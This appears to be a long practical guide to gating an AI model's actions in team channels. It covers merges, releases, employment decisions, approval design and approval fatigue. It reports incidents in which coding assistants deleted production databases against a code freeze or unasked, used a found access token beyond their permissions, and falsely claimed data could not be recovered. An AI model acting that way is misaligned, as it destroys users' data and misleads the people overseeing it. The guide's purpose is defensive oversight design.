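### From branch to release

When Leo asked why the checkout page was slow, the assistant found a slow database query and started on a fix. Suppose the fix rewrites the query and also deletes a seemingly unused column from the orders table.

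The assistant works on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code unchanged. It saves its edits there as commits. A pull request is a proposal to add those commits to the main branch, usually named "main". Reviewers comment on the pull request or approve it, and merging it adds the change to main. A release puts the new version into production, the live system that customers use.

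| Stage | How to undo it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Create a branch | Delete it | No |
| Commit to the branch | Add another commit or abandon the branch | No |
| Open a pull request | Close it | No, but the assistant reports it |
| Review | Withdraw the approval before the merge | This is where people give it |
| Merge into main | Merge a second change that reverses the first, called a revert | Yes |
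| Release | Return to the previous version, though customers may have felt the effects | Yes |
| Delete live data | Restore a backup, if a good one exists | Yes, separately |

Reverting a merge is easy in the first hour and gets harder as colleagues build on the merged code. Some companies release automatically after every merge, so whoever approves the merge also approves the release.

Leo's team could restore the old query in minutes, but reverting the code doesn't bring back the data in the deleted column. The command that deletes a column is normally in a migration, a script in the repository that changes the database's structure. That command may be one line among hundreds in a long pull request, so any pull request with a migration should need its own approval from someone who knows the database. It's safer still to release the new query first and delete the column a few weeks later,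 once the team has confirmed that nothing reads it.

A commit to a branch can do harm before anyone reviews it. If the repository is public and the commit contains a password, a stranger may copy the password before anyone deletes it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Many repositories also run automated jobs on each new commit, and a job with a production key can change the live system. The assistant should commit without approval only where the repository is private and the jobs on its branches have no production keys.

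### Putting the gate in the repository

If someone writes "wait for Leo before merging" in the channel, the assistant has to remember it and comply. If the team protects the main branch, GitHub can block the merge even if the assistant forgets. Flutter's *GitHub setup*, a guide for developers using the Flutter app toolkit, explains that branch protection rules control who can delete a branch or overwrite its history, and what requirements a change must meet before it is merged. It recommends requiring a pull request before merging. A team can also require status checks, which are automated tests that have to pass, and approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files.

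Anthropic tells customers to turn on these rules if they don't want Claude to approve or merge pull requests. In a repository without them, Claude's own judgment may be the only check on a merge requested in Slack.

Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* treats CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude reads when it works in a repository, as guidance too. It also warns that the request "Babysit this PR until it merges" can lead Claude to merge as soon as approvals arrive, even if review comments are still open. Anthropic suggests writing every condition into the task. A GitHub rule that blocks the merge until someone has resolved the comments is better, because it works however people phrase their requests.

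Teams often enforce a two-person rule by requiring one approval from somebody other than the author. In a channel, Claude is the author of its own pull requests, so the person who asked for the change can give that approval. If Leo requests the fix and approves it, no second person has looked at it. The team can require two approvals for important files, and it should check that an approval from Claude doesn't count as one of them.

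Branch rules can also have exceptions. Mintlify, which hosts documentation sites, explains in *Configure automerge for GitHub Apps* how to put its app on a bypass list so that the app can merge without reviews or status checks. That may be fine for help pages. But if an administrator adds the assistant to such a list, perhaps to get past a broken test, the assistant can merge code without anyone's approval, and nobody in the channel will notice the change until something bad gets merged.

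The live database needs separate production credentials because branch protection doesn't cover it. Only the release system has credentials for the live system, and the assistant's accounts work only on a test copy. The assistant can prepare a release, but the release system deploys nothing until the release manager approves it.

### Why channel membership isn't enough

Slack says it does not need to know whether an engineer may merge to main, because the agent "knows and controls that". Slack also lists the developer's own permissions in the code repository among the things that govern what the agent does. With Claude Tag in a channel, those permissions do not apply, because Claude acts on GitHub only under its own identity.

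Suppose the release manager limits #release to the eight engineers who may merge, and uses the member list as her record of who has merge rights. If she removes an engineer from the channel, he can still merge on GitHub. If a product manager joins to follow the schedule, he can ask the assistant to merge something, and GitHub will check the assistant's rights rather than his. If the main branch is protected, the assistant can only open a pull request, which a code owner must approve.

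Slack's records don't establish who approved a change either. Its audit log covers the creation and archiving of code channels and changes to their membership, but it has no separate entries for the assistant's actions in them, such as posting a list of changed lines. The team has to look in GitHub for the approval.

### More code than people can read

Repository rules can require a review, but somebody still has to do it, and assistants produce a lot of code. At Claude Tag's launch, Anthropic said that an internal version of the tool created 65% of its product team's code. A month later, Willison (2026) quoted Cat Wu in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* as saying that it "lands 65% of our product PRs". These are different measures, since pull requests vary in size, and neither measures how much of the code a person read.

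Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar said that an automated reviewer checks every pull request. In the most critical parts of the product, a code owner must also read and approve each change. In what Wu calls the outer layers, Claude increasingly does the whole review.

The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, dropped it for groups of files where, according to Wu, the automated reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues". After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of tests for the reviewer.

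That order is sensible, and few companies adding an assistant to Slack will have such a test set. The 100% is harder to interpret. While people still reviewed the same files, the team could compare their findings with the automated reviewer's. Once people stop reviewing them, the team learns of a missed problem only if it causes trouble later.

#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what happens to code review when developers use AI. It studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

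Developers started using AI in different months. The researchers compared each person's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This keeps a company-wide change, such as a busy season, from looking like an effect of AI.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46 and that other changes caused the rest of the rise. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and some alternative methods gave much smaller effects.

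The strain on reviewers is easier to see. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

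Percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the review figures describe roughly the same months, they work out like this:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

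People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review rose about ninefold. Some of that increase was deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting AI approve certain changes. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which makes an approval without comments harder to trust.

AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. So the decline in review seems to come from the total volume of changes rather than from reviewers approving AI's work without checking it.

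#### What flat revert rates leave out

The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat, and fell slightly across the company. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because the company would probably have reverted a larger share of its changes if the extra code had been breaking things badly and visibly.

The revert data is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because a revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

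The revert rate also doesn't show the growth in volume. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times, and a team that has to repair the damage cares about the number of failures as well as the rate. The rate also counts a broken button and a day-long outage as one event each, and it misses code that works but that nobody can maintain. He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality. In the formula for whether a gate is worthwhile, d, the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, may have fallen a lot at this company without the revert rate showing it.

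The researchers advise companies to decide which pull requests may go through without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. For most teams, the exempt list could start with spelling corrections and internal documentation. Payments, logins, migrations and the automated jobs themselves should keep a code owner, even if that slows everything else down.

### Replit, July 2025

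Two well-known deletions never went through code review. Both involved a coding assistant that a customer was using directly, rather than one shared in a team channel, but the permissions worked in much the same way.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding assistant. By SaaStr's account, the assistant deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The assistant ran destructive commands anyway after the database returned empty results.

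It then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, although the data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app. A separate production database, with a key that the assistant didn't have, would have prevented the deletion. A protected branch would not have helped, because the assistant's commands went straight to the database. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

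Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which the assistant can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr rightly doubts that this enforces a freeze, because somebody has to keep the assistant in that mode. A company can enforce a freeze by removing the assistant's write access until the freeze ends. The false claim about recovery is a reason to rehearse restoring a backup before launch, so that nobody has to ask the assistant whether it's possible.

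### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding assistant, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single command. The founder's post about it, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the hosting company's reply, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree on most of what happened:

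1. The assistant was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when its credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to.
3. It searched the files it could reach and found an access token for the hosting company, Railway.
4. It used the token to send Railway a delete command, and Railway carried it out at once.

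Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete a database. He writes that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, but concedes that Railway's setup made it easy to create a token with full access. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, but Abdelwahab says only that workspace and project tokens limit where a token works.

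Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane, writing before the recovery, understood that Railway had stored them in the volume and that they disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made those backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups. Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back.

The most direct fix would have been a token that could change only web addresses, or no token in a file the assistant could open. A token limited to staging would probably have worked too. An approval gate at Railway on deleting production volumes would have stopped the command even with the overpowered token. The gate would have had to show the approver which volume would be deleted and which live service was using it. The assistant believed it was deleting something in staging, so an approver who saw only its description might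 have agreed.

With an undo window, the deletion would still have started but would have been easy to reverse. Railway already had a 48-hour window for deletions made from its dashboard, but not for those made by programs. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explains this to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to deletions made by programs. Before relying on an undo window, a company should check that it covers deletions made the way its assistant makes them.

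The written rules did not stop the assistant. In the explanation Crane published, the assistant quotes a rule against running destructive git commands (git manages code versions) unless the user asks for them. An assistant's account of its own motives isn't good evidence of why it acted, but the quoted rule refers to git commands, and the assistant made this deletion by sending a message to a hosting company. Whoever wrote the rule surely meant to cover deletions like this one, but a limit on the token wouldn't have depended on the assistant understanding that.

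Prisma, which sells database software, says its tool refuses the most destructive commands from any AI assistant it detects until a person consents, but that this isn't enough. The PocketOS case supports this view, because an assistant that contacts the hosting company directly bypasses any check in the database tool.

### What the assistant may do in #release

When the assistant joined #release, no one had decided whether it could release anything. Given these cases, it should be able to create branches, commit to them and open pull requests without asking. A code owner approves merges, and the release manager approves releases. Changes to the structure of the live database also need the database owner's approval, and the assistant gets no key to that database. If it needs realistic data to find a fault, it can use a test copy without customers' details.

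Claude Tag keeps the keys for its connectors outside the sandbox where Claude works, but this doesn't protect a key that someone saved in the code, because Claude copies it along with the repository. Before connecting a repository, the team should search it for old keys and revoke any it finds, since deleting a key from the latest version leaves it in the history.

Then the release manager can test the limits with a harmless change to a comment in the code. She asks the assistant to merge it before anyone has approved it, and GitHub should block the merge. She has someone without merge rights ask for the same merge. Finally, she approves the pull request and has the assistant add another commit before merging. Unless the team has set GitHub to cancel approvals when the code changes, the new commit can go into main under the approval she gave the earlier version.

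## Decisions about people

An assistant can influence who gets hired or fired without access to the HR system, by posting a list of names in a channel where people make those decisions. In #release, GitHub can hold a code change until a code owner approves it, but there is no similar approval step for an opinion about a colleague, which managers can act on as soon as they read it.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

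An assistant informs when it supplies facts and leaves people to work out what should happen, as in "Marek closed 66 support tickets last quarter". It recommends when its answer states or implies what should happen, as in "Marek should go on a performance plan". A score or a ranking is also a recommendation. The assistant decides when its output settles the outcome, either because software carries it out or because people follow it without forming their own view.

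Suppose 200 people apply for a job and a recruiter asks the assistant in #hiring to rank them. The hiring manager interviews the top ten and picks one. The manager chose among those ten, but nobody read the other 190 applications, so the assistant rejected those applicants by ranking them below the top ten. The assistant is deciding who gets an interview if moving an applicant from 150th place to fifth would get her one, whatever her application contained.

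A shared channel makes this easier to miss. All the managers see the same list before they have formed their own opinions, and each may assume that somebody else has checked it. A table of facts can also become a ranking that nobody asked for, as when it sorts people by how many tickets they closed. Listing people alphabetically is a small but useful precaution.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

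Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the processing necessary, or the law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Employers will struggle to use either exception. An employee can't easily refuse a boss's request for consent, and a company whose managers have always handled performance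 themselves will find it hard to argue that automation is necessary.

Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finished in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if a manager merely clicks "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted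 as the decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The case involved two companies, so it applies most directly when an outside recruiting service supplies the ranking. A court could plausibly treat a ranking from the employer's own assistant the same way if managers nearly always follow it. The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". A company that uses rankings should at least record how often its managers depart from them.

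Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the position the Council agreed in October, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), mentions no amendment to Article 22, though it may have left one out. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament is due to settle its own position in February, and negotiations will follow. For now the existing article applies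 in the EU. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D, so British employers need to check those instead.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include using AI to target job adverts, filter applications and evaluate candidates. They also include using it to make decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, to monitor and evaluate performance, and to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits.

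Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. Writing "rank every applicant who posts a CV here" into a Slack channel's instructions might be enough, though a general assistant isn't high-risk just because managers use Slack. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting applications into folders, but it never exempts a use listed as high-risk if it involves profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. The limits of this exemption roughly match the distinction between informing and recommending.

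Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
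- stop it

Article 26 adds a duty for employers, who must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them. The Council adopted the package on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and it entered into force in July. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* explains that the rules for employment systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so employers still can't let an assistant reject applicants on its own.

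### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. The definition of such a system includes AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist a human decision that materially affects people, so a chat assistant's answer could qualify.

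If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, who can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the output is wrong, incomplete or misleading, or the person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't discipline them based on the flag.

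An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in a separate written notice, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. This is a good reason to record the reasons for a decision when making it. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages, as the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

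SB 947 doesn't cover the hiring example. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 doesn't define a disciplinary decision. It also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over that phrase.

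### What the human needs

All three laws put a person between the output and the outcome, but they describe that person's job differently:

| What the person needs | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Implied by "solely", and explicit in the regulators' guidelines | Explicit: can override or reverse the output | The employer can't use an output the reviewer rejects |
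| Access to the evidence | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Must be able to interpret the output and know the system's limits | The data behind the output, or other supporting records |
| Time to consider it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | Not mentioned |

None of the three includes time as a requirement, but the other requirements mean little without it. A manager who needs twenty minutes to read one employee's file needs four hours for a list of twelve names. If she gets the list ten minutes before a meeting, she can't corroborate anything, whatever authority she has. The company should therefore schedule the review before it sets the date of the decision.

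### Who should go on a performance plan?

A performance plan sets targets that an employee must meet by a certain date, often under threat of dismissal. Suppose six managers share a private channel, #support-leads, for a support department with staff in Dublin and Sacramento. The assistant can read the help desk's tickets. Greta, who runs the department, asks it who should be put on a plan.

Marek, who works in Dublin, was on parental leave for five of last quarter's thirteen weeks. He closed 66 tickets, 45% fewer than his colleagues' average of 120, so a careless assistant would name him. In the weeks he worked, he closed 66 / 8 = 8.25 tickets a week, about 11% fewer than the average of 120 / 13 = 9.2 for colleagues who worked the whole quarter. He also handles the complaints that others couldn't resolve, which take longer. The help desk doesn't record his leave, and the assistant has no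 access to the HR system that does.

The assistant should refuse Greta's question and offer something narrower:

> I can't suggest or rank people for a performance plan. I can post our written criteria, or collect work records for someone you manage if you tell me what you want to check.

Other requests in the same channel need different treatment:

| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
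| "What are our criteria for a plan?" | Answer in the channel. |
| "Which of Marek's tickets missed the response target?" | Give the list privately to Ines, his manager, and mention that it leaves out absences and how hard each case was. |
| "Who closed the fewest tickets?" | Refuse, because this is Greta's question in other words. |
| "Whose messages sound unmotivated?" | Refuse. Colleagues didn't write them for a performance review, and tone is poor evidence. |
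| "Who might be pregnant or about to complain?" | Refuse. SB 947 bans inferring protected status, and predicting that workers will use their rights in order to act against them. |
| "Draft Marek's plan." | Wait until Ines has made the decision and written down her reasons. |

Ines has to decide whether there is a problem. She should start from her own concern, compare Marek's work with a target he knew about, check his absences with HR and hear his explanation. She must be free to conclude that he doesn't need a plan. If he gets one, she has to judge at the end whether he has met it, because a missed target can have a cause that the ticket count doesn't show.

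These laws apply less clearly to a plan than to a dismissal. A plan that puts Marek's job at risk probably affects him significantly enough for Article 22. If he worked in Sacramento, it is unclear whether a court would call it discipline. The company should treat the plan as covered in both places, because a ranking in March can lead to a dismissal in June. By then, the person reviewing the dismissal may see only the missed targets, and not that Marek was singled out because a count did not adjust for his leave. His file should therefore record how the concern arose.

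SB 947 would allow Greta to get a name from the assistant and have someone corroborate it. Refusing to give a name is stricter than the law requires, but it keeps the reviewer's search from being biased. A reviewer who starts with Marek's name will look for evidence about Marek, and almost anyone's file contains a late reply or an annoyed customer. This bias would remain even if reviewers were good at noticing an assistant's errors.

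Access settings can enforce only part of this. Without an HR connector, the assistant can't change anyone's employment record. But an account that can read Marek's tickets can usually read everyone's, so the rule against ranking has to be an instruction, which the model may not always follow. The company should test that instruction with reworded questions, such as "who needs the most support?", before relying on it. If the assistant still names people, the company should remove the channel's access to tickets and have managers get individual records from the help desk. Someone should also check that the assistant hasn't saved a note calling Marek a weak performer.

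### Managers are biased too

Greta might object that keeping the assistant out of these decisions protects managers' prejudices. Managers have favourites, and they remember recent events better than older ones. An assistant that applied the same criteria to everyone could be fairer. The company could also test it for bias by changing a name or an age in a file and checking whether the answer changed, which is much harder to do with Ines.

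The objection is right about managers, but it assumes that they don't influence the assistant's evidence. If Ines gives the hardest complaints to people she dislikes, their ticket counts will be low, and the assistant will reproduce her bias in its figures. An error in the assistant's method can also affect every team that uses it, while Ines's favouritism affects only her own team. Marek can ask Ines for her reasons and challenge them before somebody senior. An assistant can give reasons too, but nobody can hold it responsible for them.

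The case for automation is stronger when a company has a scoring system built for one job and has measured its errors across different groups of people. None of the three laws bans recommendations from such a system. A chat assistant answering an offhand question in #support-leads hasn't been tested that way.

The company can still use the assistant to check whether Ines is consistent. After she has decided to put Marek on a plan and recorded her reasons, HR can ask the assistant how many other people missed the same target without getting a plan, and the assistant returns only the number. If the answer is four, Ines has to explain why Marek is different or drop the plan. The company can't use the count to start a plan for anyone else.

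## When an approval is a real check

Ines has Marek's records and his explanation when she decides on his plan. Someone who approves an assistant's action in a team channel often has much less information. A message with two buttons arrives while the approver is busy with something else, and the assistant waits until they click.

An approval is a real check when five conditions hold:

- The approver is entitled to make the decision.
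- The approver sees the exact action and what it will cause.
- The approver has the time and knowledge to judge it.
- The approver can refuse without paying a price for it.
- The approver does sometimes refuse.

Without them, the click only records consent, like ticking the box under a website's terms. That record may later help show, for instance, who agreed to a payment, but it's weak evidence that anyone examined the payment.

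Software can supply only some of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assistants to pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. The company has to provide the authority, the time and the freedom to refuse. If Ruth needs one click to approve a delivery promise but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, or if Kofi complains whenever she holds up a reply, she'll probably start approving more. A button for changing the request helps, because many requests are nearly right. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has an option to hand an action to a person, who can change its details before it runs.

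The last condition is hard to judge from the log alone. An approver who has never refused a request may be careless, or the assistant may never have made a request that should have been refused.

### Who should approve

Suppose Adam, a salesperson, asks the assistant in #sales to merge 40 duplicate customer records. Each merge permanently deletes the extra copy, so the action needs approval. That approval could plausibly come from Adam himself, another salesperson, the sales manager who owns the channel, or Hanna, who runs the customer database.

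| Approver | What this person knows best | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker (Adam) | What he wanted | He is checking his own request | Sharing his own private data |
| The channel's owner (the sales manager) | The assistant's job in the channel | May not know what a merge does elsewhere | New routines, posts to other channels |
| The owner of the affected system (Hanna) | What will change, and who relies on it | May not know why Adam wants it, and gets requests from every channel | Deletions, payments, releases |
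| A second person (another salesperson) | Perhaps nothing special, but has no stake in the request | Each approver may assume the other one checked | Very costly actions, in addition to one of the others |

Hanna is the best choice here because she would know, for example, that the invoicing system still refers to some of the old copies. For a message that commits the company, the best approver is whoever has the authority to make that commitment, which is why Ruth approves delivery dates.

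Products tend to have simpler rules about who can approve a request. In the Slack app from Inkeep, which sells tools for building assistants, only the person who started the conversation can approve or deny a request. In a Slack thread on Archestra's website, a developer named Korovin, who was designing approvals for a chat assistant, proposed that anyone with access to the assistant could approve any of its requests. Inkeep's rule makes self-approval the normal case. Korovin's would still let Adam approve his own merge, and would also let a new colleague who has never seen the database approve it.

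Self-approval is fine when the requester is the one at risk, as when Jordan decides whether the channel may see Jordan's calendar. It adds little for the merge, because Adam would repeat any mistake he made in the request. A ban on self-approval also needs to cover everyone who shaped the task. If a colleague replies "include the inactive customers too", she has shaped it as much as Adam has, so neither of them should approve it.

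Korovin also asked whether a second person's message should interrupt a pending approval. It should if the message changes the action. Once the inactive customers are included, the list Hanna is reviewing is outdated, so the assistant has to withdraw the request and send a new one. The request can stay open if a bystander only writes "thanks!"

Claude Tag doesn't let guests approve a gated action, but Anthropic doesn't describe a setting that reserves approvals for a named person in a channel. A company that wants Hanna to decide should therefore require her approval in the database's own software, much as a team protects the main branch on GitHub.

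Claude Tag names the approver in one situation, when someone asks in a DM for a post in another channel. If Jordan makes the request, Anthropic adds the line "Sent by Claude, approved by @jordan" under the message. Readers then know whom to ask about the message, but the line doesn't show how closely Jordan read it.

### When nobody answers

Approval requests shouldn't stay open indefinitely. In summon-claude, a tool for running Claude from Slack, an unanswered request expires after 15 minutes, according to its *Agent Permissions* guide. The tool then denies the request, deletes the buttons, posts a notice in the thread and notifies Claude of the timeout.

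Expiry also prevents outdated approvals. A promise that was accurate when Ruth received it at nine could be wrong by noon if another order has used up the stock. The time limit should depend on how quickly the facts change. Fifteen minutes is reasonable for a developer watching the work, but Ruth could miss several requests during one meeting. A deputy with the same authority and knowledge as Ruth should get the request before it expires.

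The same tool groups requests that arrive close together, and one click approves or denies the whole group. If a group contains two acceptable file edits and a risky command, the approver has to approve all three or deny all three. Grouping saves time when the items are alike, as with twenty invoices, provided the approver can remove individual items.

Scheduled work often runs when no approver is available. In July, Anthropic described routines in Claude Code, its coding assistant, as running with no approval prompts. By November, it had renamed them scheduled tasks and changed how approval works. An automated check now decides most actions, but some, such as those that match a rule to ask first, wait until a person opens the run and answers.

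Anthropic also specifies that the stored instructions for such a task "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". Other products should adopt the same principle. If Jordan schedules a weekly email to the venue, Jordan has agreed to a plan without seeing any of the emails.

Anyone in the channel can edit Claude Tag's routines. According to Anthropic, a routine also keeps running after its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. An approval for a routine should therefore lapse whenever someone changes the routine or the approver leaves.

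The simplest arrangement for night work is to let the assistant prepare everything and hold the action until morning. If an action can't wait, the approver can give a standing permission with a fixed recipient, a maximum amount and an end date. Somebody should still check what happened, because a Claude Code run can appear as "Succeeded" when the session ended normally but Claude couldn't do the work.

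### How carefully people look

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an assistant's permissions, then tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The products tended either to ask the user for approval often, or to ask rarely and give the user little control or explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode, which operates a browser, opened Gmail without asking.

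Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft under that setting without asking. The only way they found to stop this was to remove the tool. Skipping the prompt was reasonable, because a draft does no harm until someone sends it, but the label was still misleading. They describe products of this kind as giving an appearance of control. They tested five products, all personal assistants, from the outside in May and June, and some details will have changed. Only one of the 21 proposals considered a malicious user among several, a danger that matters much more in a shared channel.

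#### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect approver also accepts 97%. Anthropic has better evidence that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. But people reject plans over taste as well as safety, so the two rates measure different kinds of judgement.

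An experiment in the August announcement tests attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

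Anthropic was arguing for a product with fewer prompts, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than real employees. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for people who knew they were being evaluated. For comparison, the invoice gate described earlier lost money once the approver caught less than about 28% of mistakes.

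People seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports an earlier Anthropic study. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a share of over 40% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. They may have replaced approving each step with watching, which can work for one developer at a screen. Watching is less dependable in a channel, where each colleague may assume that another is following the thread.

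Code reviewers show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects. Between the reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

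The coding assistants may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of their work. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out. They think habit explains the pattern better, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But reviewers also have less to say about better code, so the study supports fatigue as a cause without showing how much of the change it caused.

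#### Older research

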